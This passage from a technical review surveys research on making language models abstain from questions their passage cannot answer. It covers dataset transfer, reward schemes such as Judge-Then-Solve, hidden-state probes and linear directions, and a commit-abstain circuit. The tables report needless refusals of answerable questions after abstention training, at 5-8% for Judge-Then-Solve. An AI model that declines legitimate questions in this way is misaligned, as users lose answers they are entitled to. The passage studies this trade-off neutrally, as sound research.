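Fine-tuning on examples from the target dataset helped far more. WikiHop's queries are pairs of a name and a relation instead of sentences, and no source dataset gave more than 12.6% exact match on them. Fine-tuning on up to 15,000 WikiHop examples raised the same model to 50.0%. These queries resemble the bare role labels that programs use, so the result suggests that a model not trained on this form can learn it quickly from examples but can't be expected to handle it without them.

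The training passages matter as well as the questions. TriviaQA pairs the same questions with Wikipedia articles in one version and snippets from Google searches in another. On the Google version, BERT-base answered 60.7% of questions correctly when trained on Google snippets and 48.4% when trained on the Wikipedia version. Training on all three available versions, including one with snippets from Microsoft's Bing, gave 67.7%.

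The final model in *MultiQA*, BERT-large trained on 375,000 examples, scored 73.1 F1 on SQuAD passages with misleading sentences, against 66.3 for BERT-large trained on SQuAD alone. But *MultiQA* did not test abstention, because every question in its experiments had an answer in its passage. The AGent results are a reason for caution, since models trained on unanswerable questions from one source remained weak on those from another.

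### Reinforcement learning for abstention

Developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply, have mostly rewarded them for correct answers to problems that have one. SQuAD 1.1 similarly trained span extractors on questions that all had answers. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of models with up to 32 billion parameters. One model in each pair had extra training for reasoning and the other had only instruction training. The instruction-trained models abstained correctly more often than they answered correctly, while the reasoning models did the opposite.

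The researchers also tested people. The 83 participants whose data they kept spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions, although they had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines models that notice missing information but answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues report that models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with a missing premise. They describe these as frontier models, but the lowest figure matches that of a 14-billion-parameter open model, so the range may not describe the strongest systems. They also had another language model judge whether the reasoning showed that the model had recognized something was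 missing. By this measure, the 14-billion model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, noticed the problem in 45.3% of the questions but abstained on only 18.6%. In more than half of the cases it had noticed, it answered anyway, typically by inventing an assumption.

Gu and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. Another was plain reinforcement learning, in which the model earned 1 point for a correct answer or a correct abstention, earned nothing for any wrong answer, and lost 1 point for a needless abstention.

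The third method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it tries to solve the problem. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain. The model was first trained on 1,091 worked examples of this format. The reinforcement learning stage then added rewards for keeping to the format and for giving a reply that agrees with the verdict. A reward adjustment of at most 0.1 favoured shorter replies when the model had wrongly answered, and longer ones when it had failed a solvable problem.

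All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Missing information noticed | Abstained when information was missing | Replied with an answer when answerable | Correct when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14B | None | 45.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek, 14B | Prompt only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek, 14B | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
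| DeepSeek, 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3, 30B | None | 52.9 | 21.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Prompt only | 72.8 | 65.8 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3, 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

(For Qwen3 after plain reinforcement learning, the paper's text gives 77.8% for the share noticed.)

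After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they had noticed the gap. The format largely ensures this, because the model states its verdict and the reward requires the reply to match. Noticing the gap is harder. DeepSeek's rate of noticing nearly doubled, while Qwen3 noticed gaps no more often than it did with a prompt.

Both original models attempted every answerable question, but after Judge-Then-Solve they needlessly declined 7.6% and 5.3% of them. Whether the method is better overall depends on how often users' questions lack information. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, it led DeepSeek to handle 35.8 more of every 100 questions with missing information correctly, but 3.5 fewer of every 100 answerable ones. If both errors count equally, Judge-Then-Solve is better for DeepSeek once about 9% of questions lack information. For Qwen3, which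 gained 8.8 and lost 2.7, that point is about 23%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward the model for a correct final reply and penalize any reasoning after the point where it has settled whether crucial information is missing. Across several models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, they report 14.7% better abstention on average, 44% shorter reasoning, and no loss in the ability to answer.

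The rewards that help give credit for abstaining, which ordinary training for correct answers doesn't, and discourage the model from continuing once it has found a gap. A penalty for needless abstention is also important, since Abstain-R1 declined far more answerable questions when trained without one.

It is less clear whether the gain carries over to questions about a passage. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and tested on mathematics, history, science and medical diagnosis, so their improvement extends beyond the training subject, though their main results average all the test subjects together. The medical test, MedIQ, comes closest to reading comprehension, but they used no SQuAD-style questions, which ask the model to copy a span from a paragraph. Tsvilodub and colleagues took their training and test questions from the same two collections, so they tested on new questions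 of familiar kinds. A mathematics problem with a missing number also differs from a competitive question, where the text contains a tempting answer that the model can give without inventing an assumption.

### Gains, costs and transfer

The table lists the errors that each change reduced and increased, and the evidence that the benefit extends beyond the training data.

| Change in training | Error reduced | Error increased | Transfer shown |
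|---|---|---|---|
| Three-label sentence pairs before SQuAD 2.0 | Unsupported answers to short questions | None measured | Abstention on ACE-whQA up from 28% to 76% (non-competitive) and from 21% to 46% (competitive) |
| Two-label sentence pairs before SQuAD 2.0 | Unsupported answers on SQuAD 2.0 | None measured | Smaller gains on ACE-whQA, to 47% and 26% |
| SQuAD 2.0 instead of SQuAD 1.1 | Wrong spans when the passage contains a misleading sentence | Needless abstentions | Better spans on four of five other datasets with misleading sentences, null answer off |
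| Generated negatives added to SQuAD 2.0 | Not separated by type; overall F1 up by 1.7 to 1.9 | Not reported | Not tested |
| AGent negatives instead of SQuAD 2.0's | Unsupported answers when the passage is related but wrong | Unsupported answers to human-written negatives; lower scores on misspelled questions | More abstention on unanswerable Natural Questions, slightly lower F1 on answerable ones |
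| Random name swaps labelled null | Unsupported answers after a name change | Errors on answerable SQuAD questions (F1 down 4.9); none on NewsQA | New names, and paragraphs with several candidate answers |
| Searched name swaps labelled null | Unsupported answers after a name change | Errors on answerable questions (F1 down 0.7 on SQuAD, 2.7 on NewsQA) | New names |
| Program-made self-corrections | Needless abstentions on disfluent questions | Unsupported answers to disfluent questions (F1 down 4) | Human-written disfluencies; fluent questions not reported |
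| Several datasets mixed | Wrong spans | None measured; abstention not tested | Modest gains on five unseen datasets |
| Plain reinforcement learning with credit for abstaining | Unsupported answers when a premise is missing | Needless abstentions on about 1% of answerable questions | From mathematics to other subjects, in a combined average; no SQuAD-style passages |
| Judge-Then-Solve | The same error, reduced further | Needless abstentions on 5% to 8% of answerable questions | As for plain reinforcement learning |

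## Whether newer models register a missing answer internally

Gu and colleagues found that reasoning models often noted that a problem lacked information and then answered it anyway. A model that gives only a short answer could also detect the gap and still answer, but its text wouldn't show this. Researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes from a passage and question before it replies. If these numbers differ when the passage lacks the answer, even on questions the model goes on to answer, a small add-on might be enough to make it abstain. If they don't, the model needs more training.

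The models in these studies are instruction-tuned, meaning that after general language training they were trained to follow written requests. They generate text and have no built-in null answer, so to abstain they have to write something like "unanswerable".

### Hidden states and probes

A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one of its layers. Most of these studies use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, because by then the model has processed the passage and the question but hasn't begun its reply. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. It typically multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and labels the question unanswerable if the total passes a threshold. AUROC measures how well these totals separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

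BERT's null score, S·C + E·C, is also a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, but BERT's output depends on it by design. A probe is added after the model has been trained, and the model may not use the information the probe detects.

### How much depends on the prompt

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three instruction-tuned models with two prompts. One only asked for an answer, and the other also told the model what to reply if the passage had none. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several paragraphs. For the last two, the researchers made unanswerable examples by pairing questions with a similar paragraph that didn't contain the answer.

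The F1 in the table measures detection of unanswerable questions, not word overlap. It combines precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained). The last row follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, plain | SQuAD 2.0, with hint | Natural Questions, plain | Natural Questions, with hint | MuSiQue, plain | MuSiQue, with hint |
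|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 37.3 | 91.5 | 5.7 | 85.6 | 8.2 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 46.3 | 92.3 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 6.8 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 43.9 | 85.4 | 21.8 | 85.3 | 17.1 | 54.1 |
| Always abstaining | 66.7 | 66.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

The hint raised detection of unanswerable questions by up to 80 points, but lowered word-overlap F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average. The gains are less impressive outside SQuAD 2.0. On Natural Questions, models given the hint beat a program that always abstains by at most 4 points, and on MuSiQue, OPT-IML scored below that program.

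Slobodkin and colleagues then trained probes on 800 examples per dataset, using the last layer's vector for the first word of the reply. With the plain prompt, Flan-T5 detected unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions with an F1 of only 37.3, but a probe on its hidden states reached 89.9. The hint hardly changed the probe's score, so the hidden states contained information about answerability even without it. On Natural Questions, though, the probes beat always abstaining by only 4 to 6 points.

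Models from 2026 still depend heavily on the prompt. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports results for four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on a mix of SQuAD 2.0, mathematics problems and questions that nobody can answer. A response counted as correct if it was a right answer or a justified abstention. Without an instruction to abstain, the models responded correctly 32% to 43% of the time, and a one-line instruction raised this to 58% to 66%.

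Asking a model directly whether a passage is sufficient to answer a question works well only on some datasets. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B this question on balanced sets, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model was correct 85.6% of the time on SQuAD 2.0 and 87.0% on RepLiQA, a dataset of questions about invented documents, but only 58.9% and 53.5% on two versions of MuSiQue.

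### A direction for missing answers

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used an even simpler reading of the hidden state than a trained probe. They take the hidden states of M unanswerable and N answerable examples, all from the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/M) Σⱼ hⱼ − (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ

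Here hⱼ belongs to the unanswerable examples and hᵢ to the answerable ones. We call v a direction because it points from the average answerable case to the average unanswerable one. A new question with hidden state h gets the score h·v / |v|, where |v| is the length of v. A high score means "unanswerable".

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 5) for answerable ones. Then v, the difference between the averages, is (3, −4), and its length is 5. The unanswerable average scores (12 − 4)/5 = 1.6, and the answerable average scores (3 − 20)/5 = −3.4. A new question with hidden state (3, 2) scores (9 − 8)/5 = 0.2. With a threshold of −0.9, halfway between the two average scores, the method classifies the question as unanswerable.

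Each combination of layer and token position gives its own direction. To choose one, Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the model's hidden states on held-out examples and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply starting with "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". The chosen directions came from near the middle of both models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then set the threshold on the held-out examples.

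Lavi and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, with 2,000 questions from each, half of them unanswerable. They compared the direction with a trained classifier like Slobodkin and colleagues' and with two prompts. One prompt was plain, and the other included an instruction to check the passage first and reply "unanswerable" if it held no answer. The direction and the classifier, which both use the hidden states, caught more unanswerable questions than either prompt. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the classifier caught 87.0% for Llama and 86.4% for Gemma, and the direction caught 83.6% and 81.9%.

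On datasets that supplied no training examples, the classifier's share fell by 30.2% on average and the direction's by only 7.4%. This average obscures large, opposite kinds of error, as the full results for Llama show. In the table, "caught" is the share of unanswerable questions that the method labelled as such, and "passed" is the share of answerable questions that it labelled as such. All figures are percentages.

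| Direction from | Tested on | Caught | Passed | Caught, threshold reset | Passed, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 90.5 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | 84.7 | 67.1 | 78.7 | 76.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9 | 16.4 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5 | 99.6 | 78.1 | 87.0 |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0 | 28.2 | 95.8 | 29.3 |

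With the SQuAD 2.0 threshold, the method labelled almost every MuSiQue question unanswerable, so its accuracy on the unanswerable questions alone is misleadingly high. With the MuSiQue threshold, it caught few of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Lavi and colleagues then kept each direction and reset only its threshold, using labelled examples from the new dataset. The average F1 over both kinds of question rose from 72.6 to 82.3, so most of the failure came from the threshold. Resetting the threshold did not fix the case in the last row.

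After the reset, the direction significantly outperformed the classifier in 21 of 24 comparisons, up from 14. But the researchers did not reset the classifier's threshold, so only the direction benefited from labelled examples from the new dataset.

They also sorted 100 of the direction's errors by hand, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions. Only 53 were failures of the method. In 26, the dataset's label was wrong. For example, a question about where the ileum is located was labeled unanswerable, although the passage places the ileum in the small intestine. Another 6 had grammatical mistakes or ambiguous wording, 3 made sense only with the article's title, and in 12 the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly link it to the question.

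One of those 12 is a fragment, "Top 5 leadership positions in the House of Representatives?" The passage names the Speaker and four other officers, but only to say that they get special office suites. An implicit question like this doesn't make clear what would count as an answer, either to the annotator or to the model. The sample includes only errors, so the failure rate for fragments can't be calculated from it.

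### How far the signal carries

Luo and colleagues repeated the transfer test on Qwen2.5-7B with SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and the two versions of MuSiQue. Using the direction, they classified 82.5% of questions correctly within a dataset and 80.2% across datasets. They also fine-tuned the model to make the same judgment, using LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to the weights. The fine-tuned model reached 91.2% within a dataset but only 68.9% on the others, below the 71.3% average from simply asking the untuned model. Fine-tuning on one kind of negative similarly left the span extractors in the AGent experiments weak on another.

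The direction's advantage over asking the model depends on the dataset. Both were right 85.6% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, but on the first version of MuSiQue the direction was right 79.3% of the time and asking was right 58.9%. For a new dataset, Luo and colleagues set the threshold at the median score, which requires no labels. This works because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable, but developers usually don't know the proportion in advance.

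Transfer varied much more in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a hidden state from a few active "features" out of a large set, here 131,000. Researchers hope that individual features match recognizable concepts. Heindrich and colleagues used 2,000 SQuAD examples to search Gemma 2's features for ones that predict whether a question is answerable. The best single features were right about 80% of the time on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for ordinary linear probes.

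They then tested both on four other kinds of data:

- Sulem and colleagues' short questions about single sentences. Some of the best features matched the linear probe here.
- Yes/no questions about a passage. The features did badly.
- Equations in which one variable may have no value. Several features and the probe did well at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20.
- Questions about the age of a person the passage names but doesn't describe, where only a model that already knows the person can answer. The linear probe did badly, while a few features did well.

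Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other data. Layer 20 contained good features for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD examples had selected different ones. Heindrich and colleagues' result therefore partly reflects how hard it is to find the right feature using a single dataset.

The two studies also tested different kinds of transfer. Lavi and colleagues' four main datasets all pair a question with a text that may lack the answer, while Heindrich and colleagues' age questions depend on the model's own knowledge and their equations on arithmetic. They also fitted each probe's threshold on the training data and kept it for the new datasets, so misplaced thresholds may explain part of the poor accuracy.

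*Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026) avoids this problem by using AUROC. It tests six open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the other way round, reached 0.77 to 0.90. In this version of MuSiQue, every question appears twice, once with the necessary paragraphs and once with one of them replaced, so the question's wording can't reveal whether the answer is present. A classifier that only weighted the words in the text scored 0.48, no better than chance. Together, these results are some of the best evidence that the probes detect a missing answer rather than a quirk of the wording.

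The probes transferred erratically between passages and mathematics problems with a missing quantity. AUROC between the mathematics sets and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, and between the mathematics sets and MuSiQue from 0.17 to 0.90. A value of 0.17 means that the probe ranks 83% of pairs the wrong way round. The SQuAD 2.0 range also depends on the layer. At the layers that worked best for four of the study's six datasets, it was 0.66 to 0.94. Including the other two datasets changed the best layer in three of the six models and widened the range to 0.38 to 0.94.

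Very high probe scores on questions without passages can come from vocabulary. Wagner's probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on a dataset that mixes factual questions with philosophical and subjective ones, but a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. On real Reddit questions with and without false assumptions, all from the same source, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the word-only classifier scored 0.59. Some signal remained, but much less than the first test suggested.

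A good ranking also doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a gate that makes the model abstain when a probe's score passes a threshold. The probe was trained only on datasets other than the one under test. The gate raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 points over the model with no instruction, but did 5 to 9 points worse than the one-line prompt. For the two models examined more closely, the gate triggered abstention on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within each dataset, the probe still generally ranked questions better than chance.

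The probes did even worse on conversations. The same study included 423 conversations in which the user reveals the conditions of a task one message at a time. In three of four models, probes trained on single questions scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers. They typically classified the conversation as complete one or two messages too early. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91. These results don't support using a probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 to judge whether a follow-up question has become clear.

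### Training with the passages kept or deleted

The easiest way to make a negative example for a probe is to pair an unanswerable question with a blank passage. In the other October 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared a probe trained on such examples with one trained on examples that kept the original passage. The questions, labels, answerable examples and model weights were the same for both. They then used the same labelled question–passage pairs to calibrate both probes, converting their scores into probabilities.

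The probes ranked questions better when trained with the passages kept (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.923 for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD 2.0, with a similar gap for Gemma-2-9B). Neither resetting a threshold nor calibration that only stretches or shifts the scores can close this gap, because both leave the order of the questions unchanged.

Probes trained on blank passages can separate the two classes by whether there is any text at all, which doesn't help when every question comes with a paragraph. However, deleting a passage changes its content, length and presence at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. The effect also depends on the method. When Zhang and colleagues combined a difference in means with the model's own abstention probability, Gemma's predictions on SQuAD 2.0 were slightly better after training on blank passages.

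Zhang and colleagues tested how the probes affect the answers a user would get. Each model answered all 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 development questions once, and a probe then determined whether each reply was kept or replaced with the null answer. The table gives the official word-overlap F1.

| What decides whether to keep the reply | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model's own reply stands) | 81.5 | 70.7 |
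| Probe trained with passages deleted | 78.7 | 76.9 |
| Probe trained with passages kept | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| The model's own probability of abstaining | 81.7 | 78.1 |

The probe trained with passages kept scored 4.0 points higher than the other for Qwen and 1.9 points higher for Gemma. It gained by letting more correct answers through, but it also let through more unsupported ones. Compared with no veto, it gained 1.2 points for Qwen, which could be chance. It gained 8.2 points for Gemma, but using the model's own probability of abstaining did nearly as well.

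RepLiQA is a weak test of reading. A classifier using only the word counts of the question and passage reached a balanced accuracy of 95.3%, higher than the probes' 91.6% for Qwen and 86.8% for Gemma. On SQuAD 2.0, the simple text classifiers did hardly better than guessing. The high RepLiQA scores from Lavi and colleagues and from Luo and colleagues probably deserve less weight, because length alone predicts the label so well on that dataset.

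### Readable information need not be used

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains enough information to predict whether the passage has the answer, but not that the model uses this information when it replies. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately, without regard to what the original model does next. He cites an experiment in which probes could learn to read a property from models even though it never varied in the models' training data and so was useless for their task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise notes that a hidden state can hold "leftover" information that later layers never access.

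*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a mathematical example that can be adapted to missing answers. Suppose a model gives "answer" a score of 0 for every question, and gives "abstain" a score of −1 when the passage lacks the answer and −2 when the passage contains it. A probe could separate the two cases perfectly, but the model would never abstain, because 0 is always the higher score. Adding 1.5 to the "abstain" score would fix every error, but no such adjustment would help if later layers discarded the information.

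Researchers can test whether a model uses its internal information about answerability by changing the hidden state and checking how the reply changes. Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's hidden state so that no linear classifier could use it to tell whether a question was answerable. On SQuAD 2.0, the model's detection F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its word-overlap F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. The model had evidently been using some of the information that a linear classifier could detect.

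Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the hidden state instead. At the greatest strength they tried, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted it, abstention fell to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones. The direction clearly controls abstention, but this result partly follows from how the researchers chose it, which was for how well it made the model say "unanswerable". Making a model decline nearly every question also doesn't show that it normally uses the direction to check the passage.

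### Why models answer anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions with no known answer. Before writing its reply, a model gives every possible first token a score. The researchers identified the tokens that typically start an abstention, such as the beginning of "Unanswerable", and defined the margin

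Δ = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A span extractor compares its best span with the null answer in much the same way. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model wrote in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. They also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. These models therefore often make both errors, rather than simply answering too readily.

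Each part of the network adds a vector to a running total that produces the final scores, so with one simplification the researchers could split Δ into a contribution from each part. They attached an adjustable gate to each part that could reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure either to open all the gates or to close them all. Parts whose gates stayed open under pressure to close count as answer-promoting, and parts whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. Together, these parts made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%.

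The parts of the model that promote answering are generally in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the running total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, the total then dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models give unsupported answers because the correction comes late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier shift towards answering.

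Strengthening the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Strengthening the answer-promoting parts did the opposite. Adjusting a threshold produces the same trade-off. At extreme strengths, the answer-promoting parts nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but the abstention-promoting parts left many unsupported answers even at 1,000 times their normal strength.

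Removing the answer-promoting parts made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), and lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average. Removing the abstention-promoting parts also made the models answer more, but lowered AUROC by only 0.03. The answer-promoting parts therefore seem to carry much of the models' ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They don't necessarily push every question towards an answer, because the gates sorted the parts by how their contributions differ between the two kinds of question.

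Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network on the contributions of the selected parts to decide when to abstain. It was right on 81.4% of questions, against 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen parts reached about 69%, so the selection mattered. But an existing detector that uses whole hidden states reached about 79%, so most of the gain doesn't require knowing the circuit. On two datasets not used in training, the network beat the sign of Δ for all ten models, and for two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by 6.9 points on average.
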